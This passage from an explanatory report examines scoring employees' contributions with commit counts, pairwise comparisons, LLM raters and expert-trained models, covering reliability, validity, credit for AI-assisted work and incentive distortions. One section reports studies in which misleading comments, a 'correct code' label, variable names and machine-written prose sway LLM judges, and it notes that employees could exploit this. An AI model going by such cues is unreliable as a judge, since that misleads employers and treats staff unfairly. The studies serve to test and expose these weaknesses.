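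The employer also has to decide what to show the model and how many times to ask it for a rating. Hiding the author's name keeps it from influencing the rating. Including reviewers' comments gives the model more evidence, but also exposes it to their opinions of the author. Averaging several ratings of the same work reduces random variation but costs more. If the supplier updates the model mid-year, the spring and autumn ratings may not be on the same scale.

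A rater asked for a number from 1 to 5 may give nearly everything a 3 or a 4. Asking which of two changes was harder avoids this, because the rater has to choose. The employer then needs a way to turn many such choices into one scale, and the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry formula. It gives each item i a strength sᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

Suppose the rater compares three changes, X, Y and Z, 15 times per pair. X beats Y 10 times, Y beats Z 10 times and X beats Z 12 times. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, since 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) both equal 10/15 and 4/(4 + 1) equals 12/15. Real results rarely fit exactly, so the software looks for the strengths that make the observed choices most likely.

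A department with 300 pull requests in a quarter has 44,850 possible pairs, but it doesn't need to compare them all. If each pull request is compared with ten others, 1,500 comparisons are enough to connect the whole set, as long as no group is compared only within itself. A pull request that wins every comparison gets an infinite strength estimate unless the software pulls extreme estimates towards the middle. An LLM may also be biased towards whichever pull request comes first, so the employer should run each pair in both orders.

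### What messages and documents can show

Messages are good evidence of who is in contact with whom. Researchers at IBM and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared the communication patterns of 2,600 consultants with their billable hours. According to Communications of the ACM, they found that the average email contact was associated with $948 of extra annual revenue, and strong ties to executives and project managers with $7,056. The management scholar Sinan Aral also found that people at a recruiting firm who communicated more often and more widely tended to be more productive.

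Those dollar figures don't measure what a contact contributes, because a consultant who is already successful gets more projects, and more projects bring more email contacts. Aral himself raised the question of whether a central position makes people productive or productive people drift towards the centre. An employer that rewards contacts would be paying for success it has already rewarded, or for being on many mailing lists.

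Reuse by other people is some evidence that a document is useful. Cataphora, a company that analysed corporate records, looked for blocks of text, such as a technical explanation, that spread from one employee's files into other people's. It reasoned that whoever wrote them was doing work that colleagues valued. The method requires splitting documents into blocks, and one of the company's engineers admitted that any rule for splitting might miss an author who uses unusually long paragraphs or odd punctuation.

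Measuring how much somebody changed a document is less informative than judging what the changes achieved. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) lists several measures of the first kind from research on machine translation, including HTER, which divides the number of edits by the length of the finished text. If a lawyer inserts "not" into a 200-word clause and so saves the company from a bad contract, her HTER is about 0.5%, while a colleague who replaces 60 of the clause's words with synonyms gets 30%.

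Sentiment tools classify the wording of messages as positive or negative and track the average over time. Green (2026), in *Employee listening*, reports the view of Keyia Burton, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, that such a tool can flag a drop in a team's tone but cannot show whether workload, a manager or a reorganisation caused it. Any of these would make messages more negative, and the tool measures only the wording. The average could also fall while the team was as happy as before, if its two most cheerful members left or the jokes moved to another channel. Burton recommends asking employees directly as well. Robin Erickson of The Conference Board, a business research group, gives the example of staff turnover rising from 8% to 10%, where a survey could reveal whether one poor manager was responsible.

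Tone is an even weaker guide to individual contribution. C, the reviewer on the payment page, wrote that the new version would charge some customers twice, and the message probably sounded negative. A score that rewarded positive messages would have penalised C for the most useful comment in the project.

Employers can move more work into recorded channels to capture some of what people now settle by phone or in person. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that an internal study at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, found private work in unlogged meetings and direct messages to be "invisible, confusing, and discouraged". Recording more work helps the AI agents that read the records and would help a scoring system, but it leaves employees with fewer places to think aloud.

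### Adding up, adjusting and ranking

Once every item has a score, the employer has to combine the scores. A sum rewards volume. If one programmer merges twenty changes rated 2 and another merges five rated 4, the first has the higher sum, 40 to 20, and the second has the higher average, 4 to 2. An average rewards people who avoid small but necessary jobs. Some employers might prefer to add up only each person's best few scores, which suits research better than customer support.

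Adding up scores is riskier when they come from pairwise comparison, because software often reports the logarithm of each change's strength. The logarithms of 4 and 2 are about 1.39 and 0.69, so one change of strength 4 scores the same as two changes of strength 2 combined. But the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the differences between logarithms, so the software can add 1 to all of them without altering any prediction. The single change then scores 2.39 and the pair 3.39, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. The employer can avoid this by having the rater compare two people's whole quarters of work directly, though that comparison is much longer and harder.

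To adjust for role, employers commonly measure how far each person's score is from their peer group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are). Suppose Ana, a junior, has 19 points, and her group averages 15 with a standard deviation of 4. She is one standard deviation above average. If senior staff average 30 with a standard deviation of 5, Ben's 25 points put him one standard deviation below average. The adjustment is fair in that it allows for seniors doing different work, but it also penalises anyone who joins a strong group. In a group of four, one person's good month noticeably lowers the other three people's adjusted scores.

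Heilman and colleagues found that dividing output by hours worked would be the wrong way to adjust for time among Microsoft's engineers. Pull requests rose with coding hours, but each extra hour added less, so dividing by hours would make someone who coded for 30 hours a week look worse than someone who coded for 10, even if both were typical for their hours. The researchers instead used a statistical model to estimate how pull requests changed with hours.

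Their model also includes a constant for each engineer, which would make a poor score even though it accounts for hours. The constant captures everything about an engineer that stayed the same for 43 weeks, so it mixes the effects of team and role with those of skill.

Measures that cover many years need another adjustment, because long-serving staff accumulate credit. Beck suggests making old credit fade. With a half-life of one year, a two-year-old commit would count for a quarter of its original value. A company that depends on a ten-year-old program may prefer to keep rewarding its designer, although she may already have been paid for that work through her salary.

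The last step, ranking employees by score, discards information. Scores of 25, 24.8 and 12 become first, second and third, which no longer shows that the first two are nearly tied and the third is far behind. Broad bands, such as the signals in Rippling's Talent Signal, hide trivial differences within a band but make small differences across a boundary look large. An employer that only wants to give feedback can skip ranks and bands and show people the items behind their totals.

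### Credit for work done with AI

Suppose B, the programmer on the payment page, asks an AI agent to repair the address form, checks the result and merges it. If the agent works under B's account, B gets credit for the whole change. If the agent has its own account, the filter that removes bots excludes the change from the score, and B gets no credit for the same work.

This problem is no longer rare. Ghosh's *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the new production code merged at Anthropic. Managers outside software face the problem too. AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026) reports that managers in Singapore were finding it hard to tell whose thinking was behind the work they were appraising and how much of it AI had done.

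The simplest policy is to credit B in full. The employer pays for results, and B chose the task, gave the instructions and approved the outcome. But a count of results then depends heavily on how much each person uses the tools. Heilman and colleagues compared each Microsoft engineer's weeks with that engineer's other weeks, which removes fixed differences between people. At similar levels of coding and browser time, engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks when they used GitHub Copilot most than in weeks when they did not use it. In their model, each extra hour of coding went with about 2.2% more pull requests, so heavy use of Copilot went with about the same increase as 16 extra hours of coding.

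The study is observational, so engineers may have used Copilot more in weeks when their tasks suited it. The researchers tested several other explanations. Use of Microsoft's AI tools in Word, Outlook and similar programs, which should not produce code, made almost no difference to pull requests. The engineers were also not splitting the same work into smaller pieces, since the increase was largest, at 70%, for pull requests that touched seven or more files, so the extra output looks real. Rewarding a 40% gap between two equally able programmers is reasonable if both had the same access and training, but arbitrary if one team got its licences six months before the other.

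*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's report on its own workforce, states that by August employees' interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Engineers' commits per person had risen to 5.1 times their December 2025 level, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed Korean-language summary of the report. The researchers also compared code that agents wrote with code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same folder, and found no difference in how often colleagues later deleted or reversed it.

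That is a fair reason to treat an agent's commit as real work rather than noise. It doesn't show that the average commit is still worth as much to the company, since code can survive for 90 days without anybody needing it. The timing of adoption was also not random, and Anthropic has not released the underlying data. The State of AI notes that when Anthropic reported that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, it cautioned that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

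The report also suggests that a growing part of an engineer's contribution lies outside the commits. Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person. The share of sessions that employees devoted to managing agents, for instance by writing plans for them or building tools to monitor them, rose from 10% to 22%. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) highlights the estimate that people in engineering and research would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in one week, which is about 6.4 million words at the report's assumed reading speed. Much of it is presumably commentary that nobody needs to read, but an engineer who decides well what to read adds value that her commit count cannot reflect.

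The employer could try to divide the credit between B and the agent instead of giving it all to B. Christoph Riedl of Northeastern University told Northeastern Global News that as people collaborate with AI, "it becomes increasingly unclear who is contributing to the work". Tools that trace which words or lines came from the AI show only part of what each contributed. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) argues that these tools start too late, after the person and the AI have settled the goals. The alternative is to record who introduced each requirement during the conversation. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues that did this and found that AI may have little influence on the overall direction but more on small decisions, which users do not always notice. If B asks for a simpler address form and the agent decides to drop the field for flat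 numbers, B may later believe that she made that decision.

Even a perfect record of this kind would not settle how much credit B deserves, because that depends on what her profession and her employer expect. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025), a survey of 155 IBM employees, found that the credit they gave an AI partner depended on the type and amount of its contribution and on who took the initiative. They also gave AI less credit than a human partner for an equivalent contribution. By that standard, B would keep more of the credit if an agent helped her than if a colleague gave the same help.

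Managers may react quite differently when they judge the person and not the document. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a series of experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report, knowing whether the employee had used AI but without judging the report's quality. The employee had a 68% chance of winning their trust without AI and a 24% chance with it. Real managers usually see the work too, so the penalty in an actual appraisal may be smaller. But if there is any penalty, employees would lower their own standing by labeling AI-assisted work for a scoring system that relies on them to do so.

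Some employees already keep quiet about using AI. In IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work*, some IBM staff said they would be embarrassed if colleagues knew they had used a code assistant. A study described in USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?* found that mistrust of the organisation discourages openness. An employer that subtracts points for disclosed AI use would therefore mostly penalise honest people.

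The division of work between B and her agents is less important for ranking, because the agents are not competing for her bonus. The most workable rule is probably to give everyone the same tools and credit each change to the person who approved it. But if B gets the credit for everything her agents produce, she should also answer for their faults, and holding her responsible becomes hard to defend when they write more in a week than she could read in two months.

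## Checking whether the score measures the work

An employer can test a scoring system's reliability and validity on old work before using it to rank anyone. Reliability is how consistently the system scores the same work, and validity is how well the score measures what the employer says it measures. A commit count is perfectly reliable, because anyone who counts again gets the same number, but it is a poor measure of contribution.

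To test reliability, the employer scores the same work twice. To test validity, it compares the scores with independent experts' opinions and with what later happened to the work. It makes both comparisons separately for each role.

### Scoring the same work twice

Unlike weighted counts, LLM raters don't automatically pass the reliability test. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each word. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely word, so it should always give the same answer to the same question.

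A model can score the same work differently each time it is asked. In *Measuring Determinism in Large Language Models for Software Code Review*, Klishevich, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues (2025) asked four models five questions about each of 70 commits, such as how difficult the problem was and how many hours the code would take to write. They set the temperature to zero, worded the questions at three levels of detail, and asked everything five times. For difficulty ratings, the correlation between runs was 0.69 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2.

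Low reliability limits validity. If two scorings of the same work correlate at r, the score cannot be expected to correlate with anything else, including true contribution, at more than √r. For r = 0.69 the limit is 0.83. Averaging several runs raises it. The average of n runs has a reliability of

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

so five runs of GPT-4o would bring 0.69 up to 0.92, at five times the cost. A yearly total needs this less than the score for a single commit does.

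Messina and Scotta (2026) trace the remaining variation to the computers that run the model in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*. Servers process requests in batches of varying size, and rounding makes a long sum depend slightly on the order of the additions. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and that word affects the rest of the answer.

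Newer models' output still varies at temperature zero. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of the same program in each experiment at that setting. Every version worked, and they differed in things like variable names and comments. An LLM rater may likewise word its reasons differently each time but give the same rating, so the employer should compare the ratings rather than the text.

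Lowering the temperature does not reliably make a model's scores more consistent. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025) had four models rate 400 commit messages three times at each of five temperatures. The three open models became less consistent as the temperature rose, but GPT-4's ratings varied about equally at every temperature.

Repeating an identical prompt also misses some of the error. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends a second test, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning. If a rubric that asks for "difficulty" and one that asks for "how hard the problem was" rank the staff differently, the score depends partly on who wrote the rubric, and averaging runs of one prompt cannot remove that dependence. An employer should also rescore the same set of old work every month to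 detect when a model update shifts the ratings.

### Stanford's comparison with experts

The best-known comparison of an automatic score with experts' ratings is *Predicting Expert Evaluations in Software Code Reviews* (2024), by Denisov-Blanch, Ciobanu and colleagues at Stanford University. They built a model that predicts how experts will rate a commit. To learn how large commits usually are, they examined 1.73 million from 108 organisations recruited through LinkedIn. They then picked 70 Java commits whose sizes had the same spread, written by 18 programmers. Five in six of these commits came from private company code.

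Ten Java experts, each with more than ten years of coding experience, rated the commits over 14 weeks without talking to one another. Each answered seven questions per commit, giving 4,900 judgements in total. For the two questions about time, they chose from a fixed list of values from 1 to 89 hours. The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It uses measured features of the code and takes less than a second per commit.

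The second column below shows how reliable the ten experts' average was, and the last column shows how well the model matched that average. The third column estimates the reliability of one expert alone by reversing the formula for averaging runs and applying it to the second column.

| Question | Average of ten experts | One expert | Model's correlation with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to write the code | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
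| Hours to implement it, with debugging and testing | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Author's level of experience | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Difficulty of the problem | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Ease of maintaining the code | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Structure, compared with the other commits | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Structure, compared with the best code seen | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.72 |

The model did well on time, moderately on difficulty, and poorly on how easy the code would be to maintain. Ease of maintenance matters a great deal to a company that will use the code for ten years, but the experts barely agreed on it either.

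The third column shows that experts who look reliable as a group of ten disagree a lot as individuals. An employer that checks its scores against one senior engineer's opinion could therefore reject a good score or accept a bad one. This disagreement also undermines the suggestion by Klishevich and colleagues that the reliability of the ten-person average may be comparable to the consistency of a single model across runs. The first figure describes the pooled opinion of ten different people, while the second describes one rater agreeing with itself.

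A more serious weakness is that the researchers tested the model on the same commits they had used to train it. They trained it on nine experts' ratings, tested it against the tenth's, and repeated this for each expert, but all ten had rated the same 70 commits. An employer would use the model on commits that weren't in its training data. The overlap between training and test commits makes the two results for code structure look suspicious. When the experts' average has a reliability of about 0.5, even a perfect predictor of their shared opinion should correlate with that average at only about 0.71, and the model reached 0.70 and 0.72. The researchers call the experts' average on these two questions unreliable.

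BlueOptima's *Review of “Predicting Expert Evaluations of Software Code Reviews”* objects that the experts could agree about the hours and all be wrong, because nobody compared their estimates with logged working time. BlueOptima sells a competing measure, but the objection is sound. The staffing company Proxify writes that the panels' estimates tracked actual completion time in sandboxed experiments, but the 2024 paper includes no such experiment.

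Even a perfect version of the model would measure effort rather than value. A correlation of 0.82 with coding time means that the model can distinguish a two-hour commit from a two-day one, but not whether the two-day commit was worth doing. If B's new payment page and an unused delivery-note template would each take 21 hours to write, they get the same score. AI agents also weaken the link between score and effort, because B's agent can produce in ten minutes a change that the experts would estimate at 21 hours.

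In *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?*, Denisov-Blanch (2025), of the Stanford group, separates output from outcomes and says that the research covers output. He argues that, all else equal, high output is better than low output. The measure can improve on counting pull requests. At one company that adopted AI tools, pull requests rose by 14%, but the model measured almost no rise in useful output, a 9% fall in code quality and 2.6 times as much rework. He also reports that the model's correlation with experts now exceeds 0.85.

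### The claim that a tenth of engineers do almost nothing

In November 2024 Denisov-Blanch posted on X that about 9.5% of software engineers "do virtually nothing". He called them ghost engineers and based the figure on more than 50,000 engineers at hundreds of companies. 404 Media's *Are Overemployed ‘Ghost Engineers’ Making Six Figures to Do Nothing?* reports that he defines a ghost engineer as anyone whose output, as the model measures it, is below a tenth of the median engineer's. He wrote that companies could lay off tens of thousands of engineers and save billions of dollars.

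At the time, the evidence consisted of a few graphs on social media. The project's web page, Stanford University's *Software Engineering Productivity Research*, lists four papers, none about ghost engineers. In *Engagement* (2024), a blogger who follows software research called the study junk and complained that Denisov-Blanch had dodged questions about his method and refused to share data. The 2024 paper does offer university researchers access to the model, but not to the companies' code.

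In *Ghost Engineers*, on yieldcode.blog, the software engineer Dmitry Kudryavtsev points out that only three of the ten experts were working engineers. The others were managers, executives, a director and a vice president. His main complaint is that the model does not count work that leaves no code. He spent weeks on a design so detailed that two teams could build it in parallel, and he trained new colleagues, all without committing a line. He also describes engineers who cut their company's cloud bill by millions a month after long analysis, and whose work appeared only as a changed setting in a colleague's commit.

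Kudryavtsev also reports from the graphs that, of 5,832 ghost engineers, about 58% made fewer than three commits a month and the rest made trivial changes, such as deleting a line. A simple commit count would therefore have identified most of them. The published test checked whether the model can tell larger commits from smaller ones, and nobody asked the ten experts to judge a person's whole year.

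Denisov-Blanch told 404 Media that his team had dealt with untraced work. Companies tell the researchers which employees have duties beyond writing code, and the team leaves them out. When the model shows very low output for somebody else, the team asks the company about that person. Sometimes the company says the person is fine, and the team excludes them; other times the company is very surprised. This is the right sort of check, but he didn't say how often companies cleared the person, which an employer would need to know before relying on the model for decisions about anybody's job. The check also depends on managers knowing who helps whom. He has since said that the measure works best alongside others and for teams rather than individuals, which is much more cautious than the original post.

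Some of the 9.5% are probably doing very little work. But the companies volunteered for the study, and firms that suspect a problem may be more likely to sign up, so the figure is weak evidence about engineers in general.

*Ongoing Research on Software Engineering Productivity* (Obstbaum and Denisov-Blanch, 2024) reports a smaller result from the same group, who asked 43 engineers to rate their own productivity against the global average. The correlation between these ratings and the model's was 0.17, and they differed by about 30 percentile points. The researchers conclude that self-assessment is inaccurate. It may be, but a low correlation between two measures doesn't show which is wrong, and assuming that it does is a common mistake in testing scores.

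### What sways an LLM rater

A random forest can respond only to the features its designers chose, but an LLM rater reads everything, including details that should not affect the score. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, using beginner-level contest problems in five programming languages. For each language they took 200 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution, and removed all comments. They asked six models whether each program was correct, then made changes that did not affect what the program did and asked again.

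Comments that described the task wrongly did the most damage, reducing the share of correct Java programs that GPT-4o accepted from 86.5% to 59.8%. Adding the words "correct code" at the top made Claude 3.5 Sonnet accept 82% of the correct C++ programs instead of 65%, but catch only 64% of the incorrect ones instead of 79%. A comment suggesting that the author was a beginner lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct programs by about four to six points, so a junior programmer who mentions their inexperience could lose marks without knowing it.

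Variable names and program length also affected the judges' decisions. Moon and colleagues replaced the variable names, the labels that programmers give to stored values, with 24 random letters. Gemini 2.0 Flash then caught 52% of the incorrect Python programs, down from 64%. Longer names generally made the judges more lenient. Adding a function that the program never used mostly led GPT-4o to accept fewer correct programs and Gemini to accept more. Telling the judges to write test cases before deciding did not solve the problem. Employees could exploit these weaknesses, which also affect people who simply comment a lot or choose long names.

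LLM raters may also prefer text that another model wrote. Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had language models choose between two descriptions of the same kind of item (consumer products, scientific papers or films), one written by a person and one by a model. The models picked the machine-written description more often than human judges did. The study didn't test office work and its human panel was small, so the size of the effect in an appraisal is uncertain. Still, if C writes her own summary of a review and a colleague has a chatbot write his, the rater may favour his because of its prose.

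Models have improved a great deal since these experiments, and a current one would probably make far fewer mistakes about whether a beginner's program works. The newer evidence is mixed and covers other tasks. In *CommitSuite*, Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models judge commit messages on five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the message was free of repetition. The models' answers agreed with people's at a kappa of 0.849, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

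Estimating effort is harder. For *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5-mini how long an experienced person would need for each of 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Its estimates were generally too long and correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. This test is stricter than Stanford's in one respect, because it uses real times. A correlation of 0.65 is enough to separate simple tasks from complicated ones, which is all the researchers needed, but the estimates account for less than half of the variation in solving time.

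Choosing a stronger model helps, but the consistency test won't identify one. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), summarizing earlier work, reports that only the strongest AI judges align closely with human ratings, and that smaller ones can look stable while their scores differ from people's. In Klishevich and colleagues' test, Llama 3.2 scored a perfect 1.00 for consistency on maintainability, which human experts hardly agree on. Narrow questions with checkable answers give the best results, so an employer would do better to ask a model five yes-or-no questions about a pull request than to ask how valuable it was.

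### Later outcomes and separate roles

Experts can miss the same things as the score, so the employer also needs evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It could score last year's work and then check how that work turned out, such as whether colleagues had to reverse a code change, customers reported faults in it, or a support agent's customer had to write again. The employer could also check what happens when people are on leave. If a team slows down badly whenever one low-scoring member is away, the score is probably missing part of that person's contribution.

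The employer should keep the scores from managers during this test. A manager who has seen that Ben ranks near the bottom may give him duller projects and a worse review, and the score will then seem to have predicted both. Acting on the scores also spoils the test, because an employer that has dismissed its lowest-ranked staff cannot find out how they would have done. Few developers of scoring systems have published this kind of check. In 2024 Obstbaum and Denisov-Blanch still listed the relation between a company's output and its outcomes as ongoing research.

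A score can also look valid across a company and be useless within every job in it. Suppose half the staff are seniors and half are juniors, and that seniors average two within-group standard deviations higher on both score and contribution. Suppose also that score and contribution are uncorrelated within each group. The correlation across all staff is then 0.5, purely because of the difference between seniors and juniors, which the employer already knew about.

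Checking each role separately exposes this, but only if each role has enough people. With ten employees in a role, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.9. A small company cannot validate a score for its three designers and has to rely on tests from elsewhere, which may not apply to them. Stanford's project page lists its model as available for more than 30 languages and frameworks, but the published test covers only Java. The score should also be tested across groups of people, not only jobs, because its errors can affect some groups more than others.

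### How reliable managers are

To know whether a score improves on managers' judgement, the employer also needs to know how good that judgement is. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the Latent Structure of Job Performance Ratings*, analysed ratings of 4,492 managers in two sets of data. Each manager received ratings from two bosses, two peers and two subordinates, and also gave a self-rating. Having several raters per manager let the researchers separate what raters agreed on from each rater's own habits, such as generosity or a fixation on punctuality.

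Raters' personal habits accounted for 62% of the variation in ratings in one data set and 53% in the other. The performance of the person being rated accounted for 21% and 25%. The rest was random error and differences between the viewpoints of bosses, peers and subordinates.

Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010) later challenged this split in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, arguing that earlier statistical models had understated the importance of viewpoint. In their analysis, whether the rater was a boss, a peer or a subordinate explained considerably more of the variation. A boss sees the finished report and a subordinate sees how the manager behaved while people were writing it, so they can disagree and both be right. However, the analysis also gave an even smaller role to general performance, so it doesn't support using a single rating to measure how good somebody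 is.

Scullen and colleagues studied ratings that companies collected to help managers develop. Ratings that decide pay could be more accurate, because the rater takes more care, or less accurate, because the rater has favourites to protect. If their figures hold, one rater's score correlates with performance at only about 0.5, so performance explains about a quarter of the variance in scores. Averaging several raters' scores helps, as it does with LLM raters, but an employee usually has only one boss.

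### What a correlation of 0.8 means for the bottom tenth

Suppose a company of 1,000 people has a score that correlates with true contribution at 0.8, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If the company flags the 100 people with the lowest scores, about 56 of them will truly be among the 100 lowest contributors. The company will have wrongly flagged the other 44 or so, and missed the same number of people who do belong in the bottom tenth.

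| Correlation between score and contribution | Flagged people who belong in the bottom tenth | Flagged people who don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 68 |
| 0.6 | 39 | 61 |
| 0.8 | 56 | 44 |
| 0.9 | 69 | 31 |

The errors are so common because a very low score usually reflects both low contribution and bad luck. Somebody exactly at the cutoff has a score 1.28 standard deviations below average. With a correlation of 0.8, the best estimate of their contribution is 0.8 × 1.28, or about 1.03 standard deviations below average, which is not low enough for the bottom tenth. True contributions scatter around that estimate with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, so this person has about a one in three chance of belonging in the bottom tenth. For somebody two standard deviations below average, the chance is about 70%. Many of the flagged people are close to the cutoff because a bell curve has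 more people there than further out.

Most of the mistakes are not extreme. Of the 44 people wrongly flagged, about 23 belong to the next tenth up, and only about two of all 100 flagged people are better than average. That number rises to about ten at a correlation of 0.6. A company may not mind these errors if it uses the score to decide whom to offer coaching, but they would matter to the 44 people if it used the score to decide whom to dismiss.

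Real contributions probably don't follow a bell curve exactly, which would change the numbers somewhat. The correlation is a larger source of uncertainty. Stanford's 0.82 is a correlation with experts' estimates of the effort in single commits, and employers should not use it in this table as a correlation with contribution. If effort correlates with contribution at 0.7, and the score reflects contribution only through effort, the score's correlation with contribution is 0.82 × 0.7, or about 0.57. Fewer than four in ten of the people the company flags would then belong in the bottom tenth.

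## Choosing what the score decides

An employer can use a contribution score to give private feedback, to choose whom to coach, or to decide pay, promotion and dismissal. A wrong score does more harm when more depends on it. Higher stakes also give employees more reason to focus on raising their scores, which can make the scores a less accurate measure of the value of their work even if the scoring method stays the same.

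### From feedback to dismissal

With private feedback, only the employee sees the score and the items behind it. If she spent Tuesday training a new colleague, she can discount a low score for that week, and she gains nothing by inflating a score that nobody else reads. When the score is used for coaching, a manager sees it too and may remember it when he decides on raises, so employees can reasonably treat a coaching score as a pay score.

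Pay is decided repeatedly, so random errors tend to even out over the years, but errors caused by what the score leaves out do not. Promotion is harder to undo, and colleagues compete for the same post. A score for the current job may also be a poor guide to how somebody would do in the next one. Dismissal is the hardest decision to reverse, and its effect on effort is uneven. If a company dismisses the lowest-ranked tenth every year, people near the cutoff have a strong incentive to focus on raising their scores, while people in the middle have little to fear.

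The accuracy an employer needs depends on what it does with the score. If acting on a correct flag gains the company G and acting on a wrong one loses it L, acting pays only when the share of correct flags is above L/(L + G). If coaching gains €1,500 when an employee needs it and loses €500 when they don't, it pays when more than 25% of the flags are correct. If a justified dismissal gains €20,000 and a mistaken one loses €30,000, the share has to be above 60%. With a score that correlates with contribution at 0.8, about 56% of the people flagged as the bottom tenth belong there, which is enough for coaching but not for dismissal. The calculation leaves out what the dismissed employees lose.

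Employees respond to what they believe is at stake, even if they are mistaken. Performance reviews at Shopify, a Canadian company that makes software for online shops, included a question about how colleagues used AI. *Shopify CEO* (Southern, 2026) reports that the chief executive has since said the answers didn't matter, and that asking can give a company a reputation to live up to. A question that doesn't affect anyone's pay may still change behaviour if staff think it counts, though it probably has less effect once the chief executive has publicly said otherwise.

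### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", a collection of cases in which organisations rewarded behaviour they didn't want. One insurance company wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they were underpaid but rarely when they were overpaid. The company also tracked how many claims clerks paid within two days, and writing to a doctor to clarify a claim took time. New clerks soon learned the unwritten rule that they should pay a claim when in doubt.

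The clerks did what the company rewarded without cheating, and the company lost money on overpaid claims that its measure of accuracy could not detect. Kerr thought managers make this mistake partly because they like simple, objective measures and partly because they reward the work that is easiest to see. Both temptations are strong for an employer that already has a database of commits and messages.

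Employers face the same choice when they add AI to year-end reviews. *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity company Mimecast grades employees on AI but doesn't count time saved. Kerr's reasoning supports this exclusion. A saved hour benefits Mimecast only if the employee does something useful with it, and rewarding saved hours would encourage employees to report them whether or not they used the time well.

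Also in 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made a related point about monetary policy. Central banks hoped to steer the economy using stable statistical relationships, such as the one between interest rates and the demand for money. Goodhart warned that such a relationship tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

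In a support department, the people who close the most tickets may be the ones who know the product best, because that knowledge lets them answer faster. Ticket counts are then a fair guide to expertise. If the department starts paying by the ticket, everybody hurries, including people who know very little, and the count mostly reflects who hurries most. An employer that validated the count on last year's tickets, before pay depended on it, has to validate it again after attaching a bonus.

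A measure used as a target gets worse only to the extent that employees can raise it without doing better work. Many measures remain good after they become targets, so the popular form of Goodhart's law is too strong.

### Dividing effort between two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) put Kerr's argument in mathematical form and showed that the best bonus on an easily measured task can be zero.

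In their model, an employee divides her time between a task the employer can measure, such as coding, and one it cannot, such as helping colleagues. She is happy to work up to a certain number of hours and wants extra pay beyond that. The two tasks are equally tiring per hour. The employer pays a fixed salary plus a bonus b for each point she scores on the measured task.

If b is zero, she works her usual hours and doesn't mind dividing them as the employer asks. If b is even slightly above zero, every hour she moves from helping to coding earns her more money for the same effort, so she moves all of them. Holmström and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless if she neglects the unmeasured task completely, so a fixed salary is best even if the employer can measure the other task perfectly. Their example is home renovation, where contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although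 delays are common and disruptive. A builder who hurried for the bonus would neglect the courtesy, advice and attention to detail that the homeowner also wants but cannot easily specify.

The bonus can do harm even if the unmeasured task isn't essential. In an invented example, Eva is a programmer who works 40 hours a week. An hour of coding adds 1 point to her score and 1 unit of value to the company. An hour of helping colleagues adds no points but 1.5 units of value, and they need at most 10 hours of help a week.

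Without a score, Eva codes for 30 hours and helps for 10, which is worth 30 + 15 = 45. If the company pays her by the point, she codes for all 40 hours, which is worth 40. Her score rises by a third, but the value of her work falls by 11%. A company that looked only at the scores would conclude that the bonus worked.

The example assumes that Eva was already busy for 40 hours. If she had been idle for some of her 30 coding hours, the company would still lose 15 units of help, but it would gain her idle time as well as the 10 extra hours of coding. It would gain overall if she had been idle for more than five hours a week. Managers who favour scoring tend to believe that there is a lot of idle time, as Agapitov did at Xsolla. If they are right about their own staff, a bonus on a narrow measure can be worth the loss of other work.

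Holmström and Milgrom also give a formula for jobs in which the two tasks compete less directly for the employee's time. In simplified notation, the best bonus is

b = (V₁ − k × V₂) / (1 + r × σ² × c).

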